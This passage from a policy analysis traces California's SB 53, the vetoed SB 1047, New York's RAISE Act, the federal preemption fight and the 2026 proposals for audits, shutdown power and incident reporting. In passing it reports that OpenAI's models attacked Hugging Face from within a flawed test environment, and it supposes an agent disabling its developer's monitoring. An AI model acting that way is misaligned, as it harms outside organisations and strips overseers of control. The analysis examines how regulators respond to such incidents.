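John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This support is notable because the institute is usually wary of regulation, though it is limited to a starting point.

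Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

That consensus is not due to SB 53 alone. In July 2025, two months before SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the state bills and noted a shift away from liability and towards transparency, which it attributed partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

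### A floor or a ceiling

Other states could start from SB 53 and add to it, or weaken stronger bills to match it. New York did some of each. The maximum fine for a repeat violation in its bill fell by 90%, and the bill lost its ban on releasing dangerous models. Once California had a law, companies could ask New York for the same rules in the name of consistency, and Hochul used California's text as her model. This made it harder to keep provisions in New York that supporters had given up in California.

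But Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, if she had not had a milder law to copy. Nobody can be sure she would have. If so, SB 53 led New York to drop some of its bill but allowed the rest to become law. By the middle of 2026, when Illinois acted, California's law looked more like a minimum for other states.

### The dispute over a federal standard

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and asked for a draft bill that would override many state AI laws. An executive order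 cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. Moses (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the task force's targets include California's laws, and expects any binding safety requirement to meet federal resistance.

Opponents of state regulation argue that a few large states should not set policy for the whole country. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of doing so with costly rules that will hold back innovation. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws. Londono thinks experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

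That complaint is weaker for frontier AI than for most technology, because the three states have similar requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state lets developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A company that reports within 72 hours in New York can send much the same report to California. The patchwork will become a bigger problem if the states strengthen their laws in different ways.

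Supporters of SB 53 have the opposite worry, that Congress could copy the law word for word and override all state rules on the subject. New York would then lose its specialist office and its shorter deadline, and California could not require audits without permission from Congress. The concessions of September 2025 would bind every state. Americans for Responsible Innovation had this danger in mind when it called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard.

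Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt California's newer proposals or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would also set a federal floor and would add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Transformer, 2026). They think Congress is unlikely to act within months and that the states are the best hope for quick action.

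### OpenAI's request

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, a month after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

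OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers an attack like the one in July, but would not cover a human hacker stealing a model's weights, or an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring but never left the developer's network. SB 1047 could have covered both, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered the theft and probably the agent. OpenAI's proposal would restore only part of the reporting that California had cut.

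### Newsom's change of course

Newsom went further the next month, signing *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on 18 September. It directed the Government Operations Agency to study four changes to the law: auditors working inside large developers' laboratories, independent verification of safety documents, a tested "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The order did not itself require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

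Earlier that month Newsom had signed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. But the laws weaken the old objection that there were too few qualified auditors.

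The agency's 85-page report came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), its main recommendations are that the state should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of recursive self-improvement.

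*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, lists several smaller recommendations that respond to weaknesses critics had found in SB 53. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The audits cut from SB 53 in 2025 would have had the same problem.

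### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic welcomed the report's support for independent evaluation. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei had proposed laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He did not present these proposals as an amendment to SB 53, and he opposed a general pause.

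In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to have much narrower powers to act before harm occurred, partly because it doubted officials' technical experience. A government that can block a training run must judge how dangerous the resulting model might be. Neither of Wiener's bills gave an agency the power to block one. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court to stop the developer.

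### How the new demands compare with the old provisions

The table sets the 2026 proposals beside provisions that the two bills lost.

| Provision | How supporters lost it | Who asked for something similar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audits | Veto of SB 1047, then cut from SB 53 in 2025 | Newsom's advisers and Amodei |
| Ability to shut a model down | Veto of SB 1047 | Newsom's advisers |
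| Reports of a loss of control that injures nobody | Veto of SB 1047, then narrowed in SB 53 in 2025 | Newsom's advisers, and OpenAI for some cases |
| Deadline of about three days for reports | Veto of SB 1047 | Newsom's advisers, who want two days |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Veto of SB 1047, then cut from SB 53 in 2025 | Newsom's advisers |
| State safety guidance and rules for auditors | Veto of SB 1047 | Newsom's advisers, who want binding standards |
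| Agency power to change which developers the law covers | Veto of SB 1047, then cut from SB 53 in 2025 | No prominent request |
| Fines above $1 million | Veto of SB 1047, then cut from SB 53 in 2025 | No prominent request |
| Liability for failing to take reasonable care | Veto of SB 1047 | No prominent request |

The revived provisions mostly concern what the state can find out or stop. Provisions that would make developers pay after a violation or a disaster have attracted much less interest. Newsom's advisers went beyond both bills by proposing to let state officials themselves order an emergency shutdown.

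In January 2026 Stanford Law School described SB 1047's audits, release ban and regulatory board as "politically rejected". By November Governor Newsom, who had rejected them, was promoting a plan for mandatory audits and state standards. That summer's incidents had changed the politics, so his support for audits now does not prove that he would have accepted them in 2025.

### Where the amendments stand

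As of early December 2026, California has not amended SB 53 to include any of these proposals. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom did not name them, but that two senators have announced relevant plans. Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and McNerney wants to establish safety standards and make evaluations mandatory.

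The new legislature meets on 7 December. Newsom plans to issue an executive order that week so that agencies can start preparing for laws that have not yet been passed. He wants a special session because laws passed in one could take effect sooner, but Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, will probably decide whether to call it. A bill passed in the ordinary session of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Making it effective immediately would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

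During the election campaign in September, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's ideas, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). But in November, Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, and "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

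### Regret over the veto

Mission Local asked people involved in the 2024 fight whether they had changed their minds. Nathan Calvin, who explained SB 1047's amendments for one of its sponsors and is now general counsel of Encode, regretted the lost time. He said that under the bill, the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, called the veto a mistake. Wiener said that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that events had proved them wrong.

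A former OpenAI employee, whom the newspaper did not name, estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "very roughly" by two years. This is plausible for audits, because SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, while a law passed in the ordinary session of 2027 could require them from 2028. But an audit due sometime in 2026 might not have been finished before the July attack, and an auditor might have missed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

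Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the criticism ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true only in a weak sense, because the signed law leaves changes to its scope to the legislature, which can amend any statute. Newsom ordered his study of stronger rules later the same month.

Two of the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret it. Most of the others declined to comment or did not respond. Khanna still thought that regulation belonged at the federal level and wanted an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the OpenAI incident. The attack does not show that federal regulation is the wrong approach, but two years after the veto Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to fill the gap left by the state bill's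 defeat.

### Regret over the concessions

Calvin, Bores and Wiener regretted that Newsom did not sign SB 1047. The bill that reached him included the amendments of August 2024, and none of the three told the newspaper that Wiener should have refused them. Wiener's claim that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack also concerns the amended version.

Removing the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 has made no practical difference yet, because the July text would not have required audits until 2030. The 2025 cuts also narrowed the list of reportable incidents, which had an effect within a year, since the July wording would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack.

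Anthropic has also lost some goodwill among its former allies. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. In November 2026 he signed a public statement that accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" and weakened its safety pledges. Hashim and colleagues quote the statement, along with Hendrycks's claim that many AI safety groups privately agreed but feared losing funding or relationships if they signed. The quoted passage mentions neither bill, so it is evidence of distrust between Anthropic and some safety advocates, but not of regret over a particular amendment.
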